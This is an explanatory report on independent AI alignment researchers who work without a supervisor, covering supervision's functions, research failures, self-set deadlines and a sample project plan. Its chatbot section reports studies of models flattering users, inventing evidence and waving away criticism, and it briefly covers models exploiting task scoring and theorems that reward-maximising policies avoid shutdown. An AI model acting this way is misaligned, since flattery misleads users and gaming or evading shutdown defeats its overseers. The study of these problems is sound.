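# Support for independent alignment researchers who have no supervisor

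## What independent alignment research is and what a supervisor would supply

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. AI companies, universities and nonprofits employ people to do it, while independent researchers choose and carry out their own research without an employer, professor or programme directing it. A grant usually pays for their work, though some live on savings or wages from an unrelated job. Many of these grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is closing in 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its parent body, EA Funds, has opened a successor that also takes applications from individuals. Much of the resulting work appears on two linked public forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the second of which restricts who may post.

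### What counts as independent

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth, who has lived on LTFF grants, says that independence means being self-employed and usually also following no agenda but one's own. Someone mentored by an established researcher may be self-employed on paper but not independent in this wider sense. The wider sense matters here because it means having no supervisor, meaning a more experienced person with a standing duty to follow, correct and direct someone's research. An adviser comments from time to time but has no duty to direct the research. "Mentor" can mean either. The National Academies note in *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) that a formal mentor may also have to oversee and evaluate the mentee's progress.

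Remote employees look much like independents from outside. Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston who works on the safety of AI built like a brain, has been both. In a comment on *Some advice on independent research*, by Marius Hobbhahn (2022), he said he went independent because he did not want to move city, and few if any organisations that might have hired him took remote workers at the time. The Astera Institute has supported him since August 2022, according to his review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), and he now has at least one coworker. He still lives in the same city and works on the same research problem. He remains a borderline case, since his review ends by inviting anyone who thinks he should spend 2026 differently to write and argue for it, which suggests that he is not closely directed.

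Fellowships cause more confusion, because their organisers use the word "independent". MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for ten to twelve weeks. In *Autumn 2026*, it describes fellows as working on "independent research projects" and developing their research directions with mentors. Fellows scope the project with the mentor, check in regularly and complete two milestones, which in the past were a research plan and a poster presentation, according to MATS (2026). The mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones then decide who gets a further six to twelve months of funding; about three quarters of fellows continue. This is light supervision, and fellows get less of it in the extension, when MATS expects high autonomy. Some fellows might otherwise have worked without a supervisor. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme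 what they might have done instead, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, though they could give several answers.

Hobbhahn distinguishes independent research from upskilling on a grant by whether the person aims to produce a result or to become more capable. He reports that people who ask him about independent research often realize during the conversation that they want to understand and replicate existing work. Learners can follow an existing curriculum and check their progress against it, while a researcher working on something new has no known answers to check against.

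"Independent" can also mean outside the AI companies. OpenAI used it this way in *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, which announced a grant of about £5.6 million to a fund for such research. This report does not use the word in that sense, which would include a university laboratory led by a professor.

### Who works this way

Hobbhahn had done about a year of independent research alongside his PhD when he listed five situations in which it makes sense. He drew them from his own experience and from conversations, so the list shows how varied independent researchers are but can't be used to estimate how many are in each situation.

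Some people work independently on a side project or during a transition. They are typically master's or doctoral students whose main research does not touch AI safety, and Hobbhahn thinks they are the most obvious candidates for independent work lasting under a year. He was one himself, about to take six months away from his doctorate, and later founded Apollo Research. Others have persuaded a funder to back an agenda that no existing group treats as a priority. Hobbhahn's example is Wentworth, and he places Neel Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, on a similar path. Others do not want a full-time job because of family or other commitments. Some would take a job if one existed. In 2022 Hobbhahn hoped the shortage of jobs would pass, but in 2026 EA Funds still describes organisations that can hire people as what the field is short of. Finally, some simply prefer independence because they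 want to live in a particular place, work flexible hours or choose what they study.

These people lack different things. The doctoral student already has a professor who teaches method, even if the professor knows nothing about alignment. Someone in Wentworth's position may not need direction, since nobody else shares the agenda, but needs critics willing to learn it. Someone waiting for a job needs references more than freedom. A parent working fifteen hours a week would get little from a group designed for people working forty.

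### Seven functions of supervision

Most research on supervision concerns doctoral students. Lee (2008), in *How are doctoral students supervised?*, interviewed 12 supervisors at one British university who had supervised more than 150 students in total. She found five conceptions of the job: managing a project, bringing the student into a discipline, training critical thinking, helping the student develop as a person, and building a good relationship. As she points out, her evidence is only what the supervisors recalled doing. Stan Taylor of Durham University breaks the job into ten criteria, and claims in *Good Supervisory Practice Framework* that every published definition contains all or many of them. Several of these criteria, such as recruitment and examination, have no counterpart outside a university. An independent researcher loses seven functions that a supervisor would supply.

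Choosing the problem means deciding which question deserves the time and when to drop it. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* (2026) is an outside researcher's account of trying to contribute without this guidance. The experts consulted could each speak about their own work, but none could warn that the effort was wasted, because the relevant work was not public. The case comes from governance, though alignment research has unpublished work too. A supervisor without a view of the whole field would have missed the same thing.

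A supervisor teaches research method, which includes how to design a study, run it and judge whether it is finished. One technologist Lee interviewed puts new students straight into the laboratory, sets their first tasks and introduces them to the technical staff, on the theory that they will appreciate the literature better afterwards. According to Hobbhahn, mentors in doctoral programmes and industry teams make sure people learn such skills, but independent researchers by default have no one to do this for them.

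Error correction means finding out that a claim, method or choice of problem is wrong, and acting on it. In 2025, while Byrnes was drafting two posts on human social drives, his coworker Seth Herd caught a critical mistake, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole thing. He also shows nearly all his finished drafts to language models, and says their advice is usually bad but sometimes good.

Accountability means that someone else learns whether you did what you said you would do. A pure scientist in Lee's sample keeps a weekly slot for each student and follows up if the student does not appear. The UK Council for Graduate Education (UKCGE) treats finishing on time as one of the supervisor's key responsibilities, if not the key one. Its *Keeping the research on track and monitoring progress* traces this to sponsors who penalise universities for late completion. Independent researchers' deadlines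 carry no such penalty.

Morale is the willingness to keep going when the work goes badly. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Jozdien recalled starting out expecting to contribute something original, getting discouraged, and then putting off further work for a long time. An experienced supervisor could have told Jozdien in the first month that the expectation was unreasonable.

Reputation and references help people judge a researcher they have never met. Wentworth summarises an LTFF manager's view that successful applicants usually have one of three things: an application that shows a grasp of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows the same grasp. A supervisor routinely supplies the reference. Some do more, such as the humanities scholar in Lee's study who accompanies students to their first conference presentations.

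Administration means arranging what a researcher needs to work, once there is money for it. The institution does this and the supervisor only knows whom to ask, but an independent researcher has neither an institution nor a supervisor. For its winter 2027 fellowship, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month of computing on technical tracks. Someone with a grant of the same value would have to arrange the housing, meals, travel and computing alone, along with tax and insurance.

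One person need not perform all seven. At MATS the mentor by default meets the fellow for 30 minutes a week and discusses only research. A research manager handles accountability, career plans, conflicts and even sleep, as one of them explains in *What I like about MATS and research management*. When MATS introduced the support staff, it said it wanted somebody else to hear the problems that participants would not take to the mentor who evaluates them. This split is the best reason to think that substitutes could work at all. But the mentor and the research manager both have a duty to the fellow and work within one programme. An independent who gets comments from an adviser, deadlines from a peer group and payroll from a charity may have nobody who sees all three.

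### A twelve-month grant

When Byrnes announced his first year of full-time research, he planned to immerse himself in the latest thinking about how the human brain works and apply it to AI safety. He expected the year to go by far too quickly, and he asked readers to write to him because exchanging lots of ideas would help. Grantees often begin with little more than a plan, an end date and an email address.

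Suppose a researcher has twelve months to find out whether a simple classifier can use the numbers a language model computes internally to detect when the model is stating a falsehood. The timetable a supervisor might suggest for this hypothetical project comes largely from Lee's interviews and MATS.

A supervisor reads the research plan before the project starts. Hobbhahn recommends a plan of two or three pages covering the goal, the steps, the relation to other work and how the result would help. If the researcher proposes to test five models, the supervisor might advise testing only one. A funder may already have approved all five, since by Hobbhahn's account the proposal only has to look plausible to someone with general knowledge of alignment. Once the project starts, the supervisor and researcher meet weekly, so if the researcher gets stuck rebuilding a dataset, the supervisor can notice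 after a week, before it takes a month.

By month three, one of Lee's technologists expects to have finished the literature survey, and a MATS fellow has presented a poster to strangers. By month six, the same technologist wants the focus fixed. Our researcher's classifier might by then score well on its training sentences but badly on new topics. A supervisor who has seen this before would suspect that it learned to recognise subject matter and would ask for true and false sentences on the same subject, which takes ten minutes. Without a supervisor, the researcher may not think of this until month eight, or may publish the good score.

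Around month nine, the supervisor reads a draft and cuts the claims the data don't support. Soon afterwards, the two discuss what the student will do next and who will write recommendation letters. At the end of the first year, Lee's technologist requires a formal report before the student can continue.

Hobbhahn has sketched, as a guess, how a grant-funded year of independent research tends to go by default. The researcher makes early progress, hits a roadblock and cuts the project down, then finds it still too ambitious and cuts it again. As the money runs out, they write up an unfinished fragment. Readers are kind about it, but the researcher is dissatisfied. The guess fits the timing of a one-year grant, because a supervisor would have intervened months before each cut. After twelve months, a doctoral student has used only a third of a typical three-year term, much of it under weekly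 direction, while the grantee has to have something to show.

### What the substitutes claim to replace

Hobbhahn's remedies are early feedback on a written plan, collaborators, organised programmes and a commitment to publish whatever happens. Others recommend shared offices or a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grant money for a person without their own legal entity. The table lists what advocates can claim for each substitute and a condition that must hold for the claim to be true.

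| Substitute | Functions claimed | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Self-management: written plans, self-set deadlines, regular reviews | Accountability, morale, part of choosing the problem | The researcher keeps deadlines that nobody enforces, and drops a failing project unprompted |
| Peer group | Accountability, morale, error correction | Members keep attending, and know enough to see each other's mistakes |
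| Remote adviser | Choosing the problem, teaching method, error correction, references | Comments come before the time is spent, and the adviser sees enough work to vouch for it |
| Public feedback: forum comments, editing, review | Error correction, reputation | Competent people read the work and say what is wrong with it |
| Shared office | Morale, accountability, some teaching of method | The people at the next desks work on related problems and talk about them |
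| Administrative host, such as a fiscal sponsor | Administration | The host saves more research time than its fee would have bought |

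## How research goes wrong when nobody corrects it

Independent researchers and their advisers describe six intellectual failures. A project shrinks until its result no longer bears on the question that justified it. A researcher switches topics before getting good at any of them, or attempts original results without the background to produce them. Someone reads for months without reaching a decision. Another researcher develops ideas in a private vocabulary, so nobody else can check them. A chatbot's praise convinces someone that a mistaken idea is a discovery. Loneliness and self-doubt often accompany these failures, but all six can also happen to a researcher in good spirits.

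### Projects that shrink

On the default path that Hobbhahn sketched for a grant-funded year, the researcher cuts the project down twice and publishes a fragment. Cutting a project down is often right, but it becomes a failure when the researcher keeps whatever there is still time to finish and stops asking whether that part matters by itself. Suppose the project on the hypothetical classifier for detecting a language model's false statements was meant to find out whether one method works across several models and many subjects. Halfway through the grant the researcher drops all but one model, and with two months left drops the unfamiliar subjects too. The write-up then reports high accuracy on the dataset that was easiest to build. Each cut made sense given the time left, but a detector is of little use unless it works on new subjects, and the second cut removed the test of that.

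Hobbhahn notes that a supervisor might urge a student to drop a failing project, whereas an independent researcher has to decide alone. He suggests asking, as grantmakers do, how likely it is that exploring further would change the final decision. He often drops a project early because he can tell that it would not be worth the effort even if it succeeded. But a researcher who has already spent months on a project has a reason to favor continuing. This is an argument for getting feedback early, as he recommends, before the work has been wasted, but not while the plan is so rough that it attracts comments the researcher could have made alone.

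The path is a composite, not the history of any one grant. Hobbhahn says his own independent research was a great experience, but he expects the path to be common because the researcher has to initiate anything that would improve on it, from finding collaborators to setting deadlines, and newcomers often don't know that they can.

### Switching topics and starting too high

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) records, with dates, the four years he spent trying to enter the field. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. From April 2016 he spent a year as a research student at the local university, studying what happens when someone interrupts a program that learns from rewards. In 2017 he began implementing a planning algorithm, hoping that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, would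 hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit, and improved one of its programs, but did not get the job. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. During 2019 he built another program, drew up 23 possible research projects, chose one of them and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time.

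Each time Möhn switched topics, he lost the skill he had built up in the previous one and was, as he puts it, starting from scratch. He also lost touch with the researchers who worked on it. He aimed for results before he had the foundations, so he had to learn the basics during each project, which delayed the results that might have persuaded a funder to continue.

Möhn has changed his mind about which failure mattered more. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had been trying from the beginning to produce results and get hired, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. In December 2020 he wrote that doing projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, and wondered whether that area should have been programming language theory, which already interested him. He tried neither the two years of study nor the related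 projects, so his case can't show which would have worked.

When another community member asked what could have been different, Möhn wished he had had a mentor from early 2016 who was patient with beginners and had time for a weekly video call. The mentor would have set the structure of the relationship, because Möhn would not have known what structure was good. The mentor should also have noticed that he lacked machine learning and told him to study whatever he enjoyed in AI for a year or two, without attempting research or applying for jobs, since each application could take him a week. Möhn is describing a supervisor, because an adviser who waited for questions would have heard about his current project but not about the gap in his knowledge. He was enrolled at a university for the first of the four years and still had no such person.

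A mentor might not have been enough for Möhn. He calls funding the main requirement, and two funds, including the LTFF, had rejected him. He also lived far from other alignment researchers and had family reasons for not wanting to move. He got his dawdling under control only as the money ran out.

Jozdien also aimed at original work too early but, unlike Möhn, reports benefiting from it. The attempt failed because Jozdien lacked the context to know what was new or which parts would be difficult. But it drew real feedback, and Jozdien started thinking about the hard part of the problem only after that. A supervisor who had forbidden the attempt would have spared Jozdien the discouragement, but Jozdien might not have learned the lesson.

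### Reading without a stopping point

A full-time contractor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, finished a project one September, unsure what research would make AI safe. MIRI had traditionally held that its own research was hard and terrible, but that nobody else's was on track to succeed. The contractor agreed about MIRI's research and set out to test the claim about everyone else's by reading, thinking, writing notes and talking to many people.

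The plan was to stop and re-evaluate at the end of the month. When that date came, the contractor still had no answer, decided that a little more thinking would produce one, and set no new date. The contractor spent two more months writing notes, imagining dialogues and trying to restate the disagreement, and ended up getting almost nothing done. The contractor was embarrassed by the lack of progress and avoided other people, including anyone who might have interrupted.

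The date failed because the contractor had not decided what to do if the question was still open by then. Fairness made things worse, because the contractor wanted to understand MIRI's view well enough to argue for it before rejecting it. Without a limit on effort, as the contractor later saw, that principle allows only accepting the view or investigating it for ever. A supervisor could have asked in October what the contractor would do if the question never got settled, even without knowing whether MIRI was right.

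The contractor got unstuck by deciding to learn whatever skills someone was offering to teach, and in January took ARENA, a machine learning engineering course in London. There the contractor explained half-formed ideas to other participants, and a researcher at Apollo Research spent a weekend helping to build a first version of an experiment. Within the month the contractor had a research project. The autumn's reading may have supplied some of its ideas, but they became testable only after the contractor had to explain them to somebody.

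Later the contractor led four junior researchers through SPAR, a mentoring programme with a three-month plan and a final deadline. The contractor put off questions whose answers might have meant abandoning much of the work, and the team carried on too long with broken assumptions. The programme's structure also discouraged changes of direction, because dropping a line of work meant dropping a mentee's contribution. The deadline ensured that the team delivered something, but somebody still had to ask whether the work was worth finishing. A second round went better.

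### Private vocabulary

Researchers need new words for new ideas, but their work goes wrong when they reason in those words and can't give an example of what the words mean. A reader then has nothing to compare the claims with and can't find the mistake.

Alex Turner, who received his doctorate from Oregon State University in 2022, has published an example from his own work. In an online chat about how values might work inside a mind, he wrote about circuits that keep their weight by deferring to a market prediction. He then tried and failed to explain how this would apply to a specific value, an aversion to stealing, and concluded in the same message that he didn't really know what he was talking about.

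Turner caught the problem himself because he habitually asks for examples, from friends as well as colleagues. A researcher without that habit needs a listener, who doesn't have to be an expert, since anyone can ask for an example and notice when the researcher can't give one. Private vocabulary is therefore one of the easier failures to prevent without a supervisor, provided the researcher talks to someone who is willing to admit confusion.

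A chatbot is a poor check on a researcher's ideas. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the LessWrong contributor eggsyntax, lists novel terminology and words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence" among the signs that a chatbot has misled someone. In the cases eggsyntax has read, the claims are often too vague to yield a definite prediction.

### Breakthroughs confirmed by a chatbot

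Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and validating their opinions. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) traces this to training. Developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate highly, and the model is very good at inferring from small clues what a particular person would like. Someone who writes like a serious researcher on the verge of solving a fundamental problem gets the replies that such a researcher's assistant might give in a film. The essay's list of typical results includes the discovery of a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion.

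Praise of this kind misleads because it carries no information. Suppose a researcher gives a new idea a 1% chance of being right and shows it to a critic who praises 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. The critic's praise multiplies the odds by nine, and praise from three such independent critics raises the probability to about 88%. Praise from a chatbot that praises good and bad ideas equally often should leave the probability at 1%, but a user who treats three enthusiastic replies as praise from three independent critics arrives at 88%. According to the essay, asking the chatbot to be brutally honest doesn't help, because it then criticises everything, which is just as uninformative.

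*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that even someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires is at risk of being led into delusion by a sycophantic chatbot. Such chatbots often invent supporting evidence as well as agreeing. The paper also cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with chatbots made people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Allan Brooks, for example, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Other cases involve spiritual revelations, so we can infer little about researchers from the total.

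*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined what chatbots wrote to people in delusional spirals. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6%. They often rephrased and extended something the user had written, then added that the thought was unique and had large implications. They sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. A supervisor who behaved this way would be worse than none, because a student with no supervisor at least knows that nobody has checked the work.

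eggsyntax recommends giving the idea to a different model, with no memory of earlier conversations and no hint of who wrote it, and deciding beforehand how much weight its verdict will carry. The user should not take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. Next comes a specific hypothesis, a prediction registered in advance and an experiment that could refute it. Only then should the author ask other people to read the work.

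Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that much good science has no hypothesis or experiment of its own. He would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed but feared that people who had been misled would use any exception to excuse themselves.

A later commenter was using a chatbot to organise the reasoning for a theory in the style of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Reading eggsyntax's list was crushing, but the commenter half decided that the warning did not apply, because the project was theoretical and the chatbot had not originated the ideas, and carried on. Experts did not answer emails, and the commenter would not post the ideas publicly in case they were good. The remaining option was a journal, whose reviewers would have to make an honest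 attempt to judge them. The theory may still be sound, and the commenter complained that warnings of this kind can also discourage people whose ideas are sensible.

eggsyntax, who has led experiments in which models proposed and tested hypotheses in invented scientific domains, points out that using a chatbot does not by itself make work worthless. Byrnes can safely consult language models about his drafts because he knows his subject well enough to discard most of their advice, but a newcomer who consults a chatbot because no expert is available doesn't know enough to filter its advice this way.

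### How common the failures are

Personal accounts can't show how common these failures are. Möhn and the MIRI contractor chose to publish their stories, but most people who drift out of a field don't. Hobbhahn had talked mainly to people considering independent research, and they may differ from those who never sought advice. A handful of retrospectives is also a small sample compared with the LTFF's hundreds of grants, even if only some of those went to independent alignment researchers.

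The available counts don't show how often chatbots lead independent researchers astray. Nobody knows the total number of users from which the Human Line Project's cases are drawn, and the 37.5% is a share of messages in conversations that had already gone wrong. LessWrong's moderators have a standard reason for rejecting posts that look like products of a "sycophancy trap", so they must see such posts repeatedly, but we don't know what share of independent researchers write them.

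The accounts are better evidence of how research goes wrong, because only the contractor could report their own thoughts when the September date passed. They are weaker evidence of how to fix it, as Möhn's changing explanations show. Funders could measure some of these problems by comparing each proposal with what the grantee had published a year later. This would reveal projects that shrank or changed topic, but not months of reading that didn't show up in the published work.

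### A mistake made under supervision

The lack of a supervisor may not have caused these failures. Turner had a supervisor and still, by his own account, spent thousands of hours proving theorems based on a mistaken idea of reward.

The best known of the theorems appear in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Turner wrote with several co-authors. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner proved that in a range of situations, most ways of assigning rewards have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid being switched off. For example, an agent might either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If the rewards of the four states are random, being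 off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so staying on is optimal the other three quarters.

The theorems are mathematically sound, but they describe policies that maximise reward, so they apply to a trained AI system only if training produces such a policy. In July 2022 Turner argued that in general it does not. His revised view was that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may end up aiming at tidy rooms rather than at reward. Checking the proofs would not have exposed this problem, because the doubtful step was applying the theorems to trained systems.

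Many people had a chance to object. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), thanks his supervisor Prasad Tadepalli, his earlier supervisor Alan Fern and the professors on his committee. Tadepalli also co-wrote the paper on optimal policies, which thanks its anonymous reviewers and 29 named people, including Möhn and Byrnes, for their feedback. Turner later acknowledged that Byrnes had pointed out part of the mistake by remarking that even experts sometimes talk loosely as if such programs plan to maximise future reward.

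Turner attributes this to the field sharing the assumption. He had studied reinforcement learning theory for his doctorate and found the same assumption in its textbooks. A supervisor who learned from those textbooks can correct a departure from them much more easily than an error in them. Turner's insight came from many conversations with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, who kept challenging Turner's assumptions and had no authority over him.

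Turner's case is weaker evidence against supervision than it first appears, because Tadepalli supervised him loosely. Turner thanks him for the freedom to pursue his own directions even before it was clear that they made sense, and he had changed supervisors so that he could work on AI safety. In 2019 a fellow researcher, Daniel Filan, advised Turner to write out a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and went back to proving theorems, which was more comfortable. He now thinks he should have done it anyway and stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. A stricter supervisor could have insisted on Filan's exercise, but could also have insisted on a conventional thesis topic.

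It is also unclear how much of an error there was to catch. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts a dispute in which the writer Gwern argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. After language models had begun to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks, Turner (2025) defended his claim that reward is not the target in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He has conceded that in 2022 he did not understand how earlier training on text might let a model form thoughts about reward. Some of the work also still holds after the correction, because a later chapter of the dissertation extends the results to many non-optimal decision-making procedures.

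A supervisor could plausibly have prevented Möhn's missing foundations and the contractor's lost autumn, because an experienced person would recognise either problem within weeks. A supervisor would have been less likely to correct Turner's mistake, because that took someone who doubted what the experts believed, and a supervisor is usually one of those experts.

### Problems that are hard to explain

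In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a general argument against deference. He worked on alignment for about a decade and has tried to mentor others, with what he says is unknown success. He argues that the most important problems, such as "What are values?", tend to be illegible, meaning hard to state in a form that outsiders can evaluate. Such problems attract less funding, mentorship and collaboration than they deserve. Newcomers also defer to others on many questions without noticing, and can spend years on a topic they chose because of an assumption they hadn't examined.

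If Benson-Tilsen is right, a conscientious supervisor can do harm by steering a student away from projects whose progress is hard to judge, because the supervisor has a duty to keep the student on track. Turner's experience fits this in part. He recalls skipping confusing passages by high-status authors because he assumed he was misreading them. One reader of his retrospective replied that most of these social mistakes looked like normal ways of learning during a doctorate. That is fair, since a student who doubted everything in the first year would learn very little.

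Even if the important problems are mostly illegible, it does not follow that a given illegible problem is likely to be important, because a deep problem and a confused one look alike to outsiders. Both come with new terms, few collaborators and experts who don't reply. Benson-Tilsen says his own summary of the core challenges is written in a way that probably won't be very useful to readers, which could be a sign of either. He acknowledges that he offers no evidence for his advice, and when a commenter invited him to debate a researcher with a different approach, he called his position on method basically a guess.

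But he does not defend working uncorrected. He warns against questioning whichever assumption is easiest to question as a way to avoid hearing what others have learned. His main exercise is to propose a complete design for safe AI and then find the fundamental reason it can't work, and to do this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He advises mentors of motivated people to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying a wider variety of moves without saying where to put a foot.

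Supervisors usually both guide the choice of problem and correct errors. Benson-Tilsen objects to letting someone else choose the problem, but he wants far more error correction than most researchers get. An independent researcher with an illegible problem therefore has good reason to ignore a senior person's opinion of the topic, but still needs someone who will keep challenging the proposed answers. Pope did this for Turner as a peer.

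## Managing one's own work, time and morale

A researcher working alone can write a plan, set dates for reviewing it and record where the time goes. These practices help most with choosing a problem, and especially with dropping a bad one. They can't provide accountability, which requires a second person, and morale depends partly on company as well as on habits. Researchers also can't write their own references, although strangers can judge their finished work. A textbook can teach part of research method, but readers may not notice when they have misunderstood it.

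Researchers working alone can correct the mistakes they know to look for. One independent experimental alignment researcher holds imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, who challenges the project without favouring decisions already made, and writes up the minutes. This may reveal a neglected priority, but the characters know only what the researcher knows, and the researcher admits to having no strong evidence yet that the resulting work is good. Turner's doubts about reward came from arguing with Pope, and an imaginary outsider would probably not have raised them.

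### A written plan and a promised output

Hobbhahn wants the two- or three-page plan finished before the work starts. It is most useful to show it to someone more senior, who should say whether the project is worthwhile and whether one person can do it independently. Busy people can't be expected to comment in detail, so a short plan that gets a yes or no on those two points is enough.

The plan should also state what the researcher wants from the project. Unlike students, independent researchers don't finish with a degree, so they have to make their own certificate, as Hobbhahn puts it. Someone who plans to work alone for six months and then apply for jobs needs to show that they understand the current state of their area and can add to it. Someone who hopes for several years of funding needs to show that they have a solid plan and can carry it out. A careful replication might serve the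 job applicant well, and Hobbhahn rejects the common belief that new research is better than replication.

He also commits from the beginning to publishing a post that answers the research question. The post may report that he tried several methods and none worked, so he can keep the commitment even though, as some researchers object, research results are too unpredictable to plan. If our hypothetical researcher promises to find out whether a classifier for false statements works on unfamiliar subjects, then "it does not" is a complete answer. A high score on familiar subjects wouldn't answer the question, so this wording makes it harder to shrink the project without noticing.

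Hobbhahn finds that it is often most effective to alternate between reading and experiments, even if the process is messy. He also finds that people waste effort by trying to understand every related paper first or by finishing every paper they start. He recommends planning each project separately and adapting the plan along the way, since some projects should begin with code and others with the literature.

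### Deciding when to stop

A researcher deciding whether to stop or continue needs a date for re-evaluating, a result they can check, and a planned action for each possible result, including an unclear one. The MIRI contractor's lost autumn showed that a date alone is not enough.

When no single measurement can settle the matter, the researcher can use Hobbhahn's test, which is to estimate how likely further exploration is to change the final decision. The researcher then has to weigh that likelihood against the time exploration would take. Suppose a researcher is inclined to drop a project but could spend four more weeks on it. If those weeks did change the decision, the project would turn out to be worth as much as twenty weeks on the next best idea. With a 5% chance of that, the expected gain is one week, which is less than the four spent, so the researcher should stop. With a 30% chance,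 the expected gain is six weeks, so it makes sense to continue. The break-even chance is 20%, where the expected gain equals the four weeks spent.

Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and a researcher who has grown attached to the project will guess too high. Writing the rule before the work starts helps, because there is little to be attached to yet. A written rule also protects against giving up too soon. The researcher who holds imaginary meetings advises being ready to drop things, but never because they are hard, and keeps the time for asking why a project matters separate from the time for working on it. With a decision date set, someone who has a bad day can wait until then to consider whether to quit.

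### Experiments on self-set deadlines

The best-known evidence on this subject is no longer usable. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people performed best under evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else, less well under deadlines they chose themselves, and worst with a single deadline at the end. In one experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, against 71 for those with only a final deadline. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

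The retraction followed an analysis of the original data files. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) showed that 18 of the 20 participants in the group with only a final deadline had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. They believe that someone severely tampered with the data or made it up. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, which covers the paper's classroom study, they concluded that someone had altered 13 of the 49 final grades in the section where students chose their own deadlines. The altered grades had produced the finding of most interest to people without a supervisor, that students who spread out their own deadlines did better than those who did not. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, accepted that much or all of it was false and asked for the retraction. Ariely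 has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 university students. About nine in ten of the students who could set their own deadlines did so, and they spread them over the three weeks. But the three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or money earned, and fewer than half of all participants handed in all three texts. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people in 2024 gave virtually the same results. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence against the very large effect claimed in 2002. They could have missed a modest effect, because Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the original data, and only fairly large differences can be detected reliably with groups of about 40.

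Strict deadlines may do harm. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014), Bisin and Hyndman paid students $15 for each of three long lists they alphabetized within two weeks. Students who missed the deadline for a list could no longer earn the money for it. Those who were free to set their own deadlines completed the fewest lists, significantly fewer than students who had only the final deadline (p = 0.043). The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, however, because among students who had the choice, those who set deadlines finished about as many lists as those who did not. Participants also overestimated how many lists they would finish.

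*Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010) tested a longer task, in which participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. One group also had to log a minimum number of hours in each of the first four weeks, and anyone who missed a minimum failed. About 40% of this group succeeded, compared with over 60% of those with only a final deadline.

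Gentler commitments have worked better, at least when someone else proposes them. *Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance* (Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk, 2019) tested a non-binding agreement to stay on track for graduation. Students offered the agreement were more likely to register for exams, sit them and pass them. Procrastinators gained most, while reminders without the agreement had no effect. *Helping Students to Succeed* (Brade, Himmler and colleagues, 2024), which followed a cohort for six years, reports that the offer also raised the number of credits students earned per semester.

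These students committed to a timetable that their university had already worked out, whereas an independent researcher also has to write the timetable. *Soft commitment*, another field study of students, is closer to that situation because the commitments were self-imposed. Many students wanted one, a remarkably high share failed to keep it, and there was no evidence that the commitments affected grades.

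Researchers therefore have little reason to expect a self-imposed deadline to make them produce more. Setting a date can still be useful as a time to consider whether to continue the project. None of the experiments tested this use, because a proofreader knows from the start what each correction will earn. The results do suggest that a missed date should lead to a review and carry no penalty.

### A twelve-week plan with two decision dates

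The plan below is for a smaller version of the hypothetical project on detecting false statements. The researcher uses one language model and a set of sentences, half true and half false, and has promised a post on whether the classifier works on subjects it was not trained on.

| Weeks | Work | Rule written in week 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the plan and send it to one experienced reader | None |
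| 2–4 | Train the classifier on five subjects | **End of week 4:** continue if it classifies at least 80% of unseen sentences on those five subjects correctly. Otherwise stop, spend two weeks writing up the failure and plan something else |
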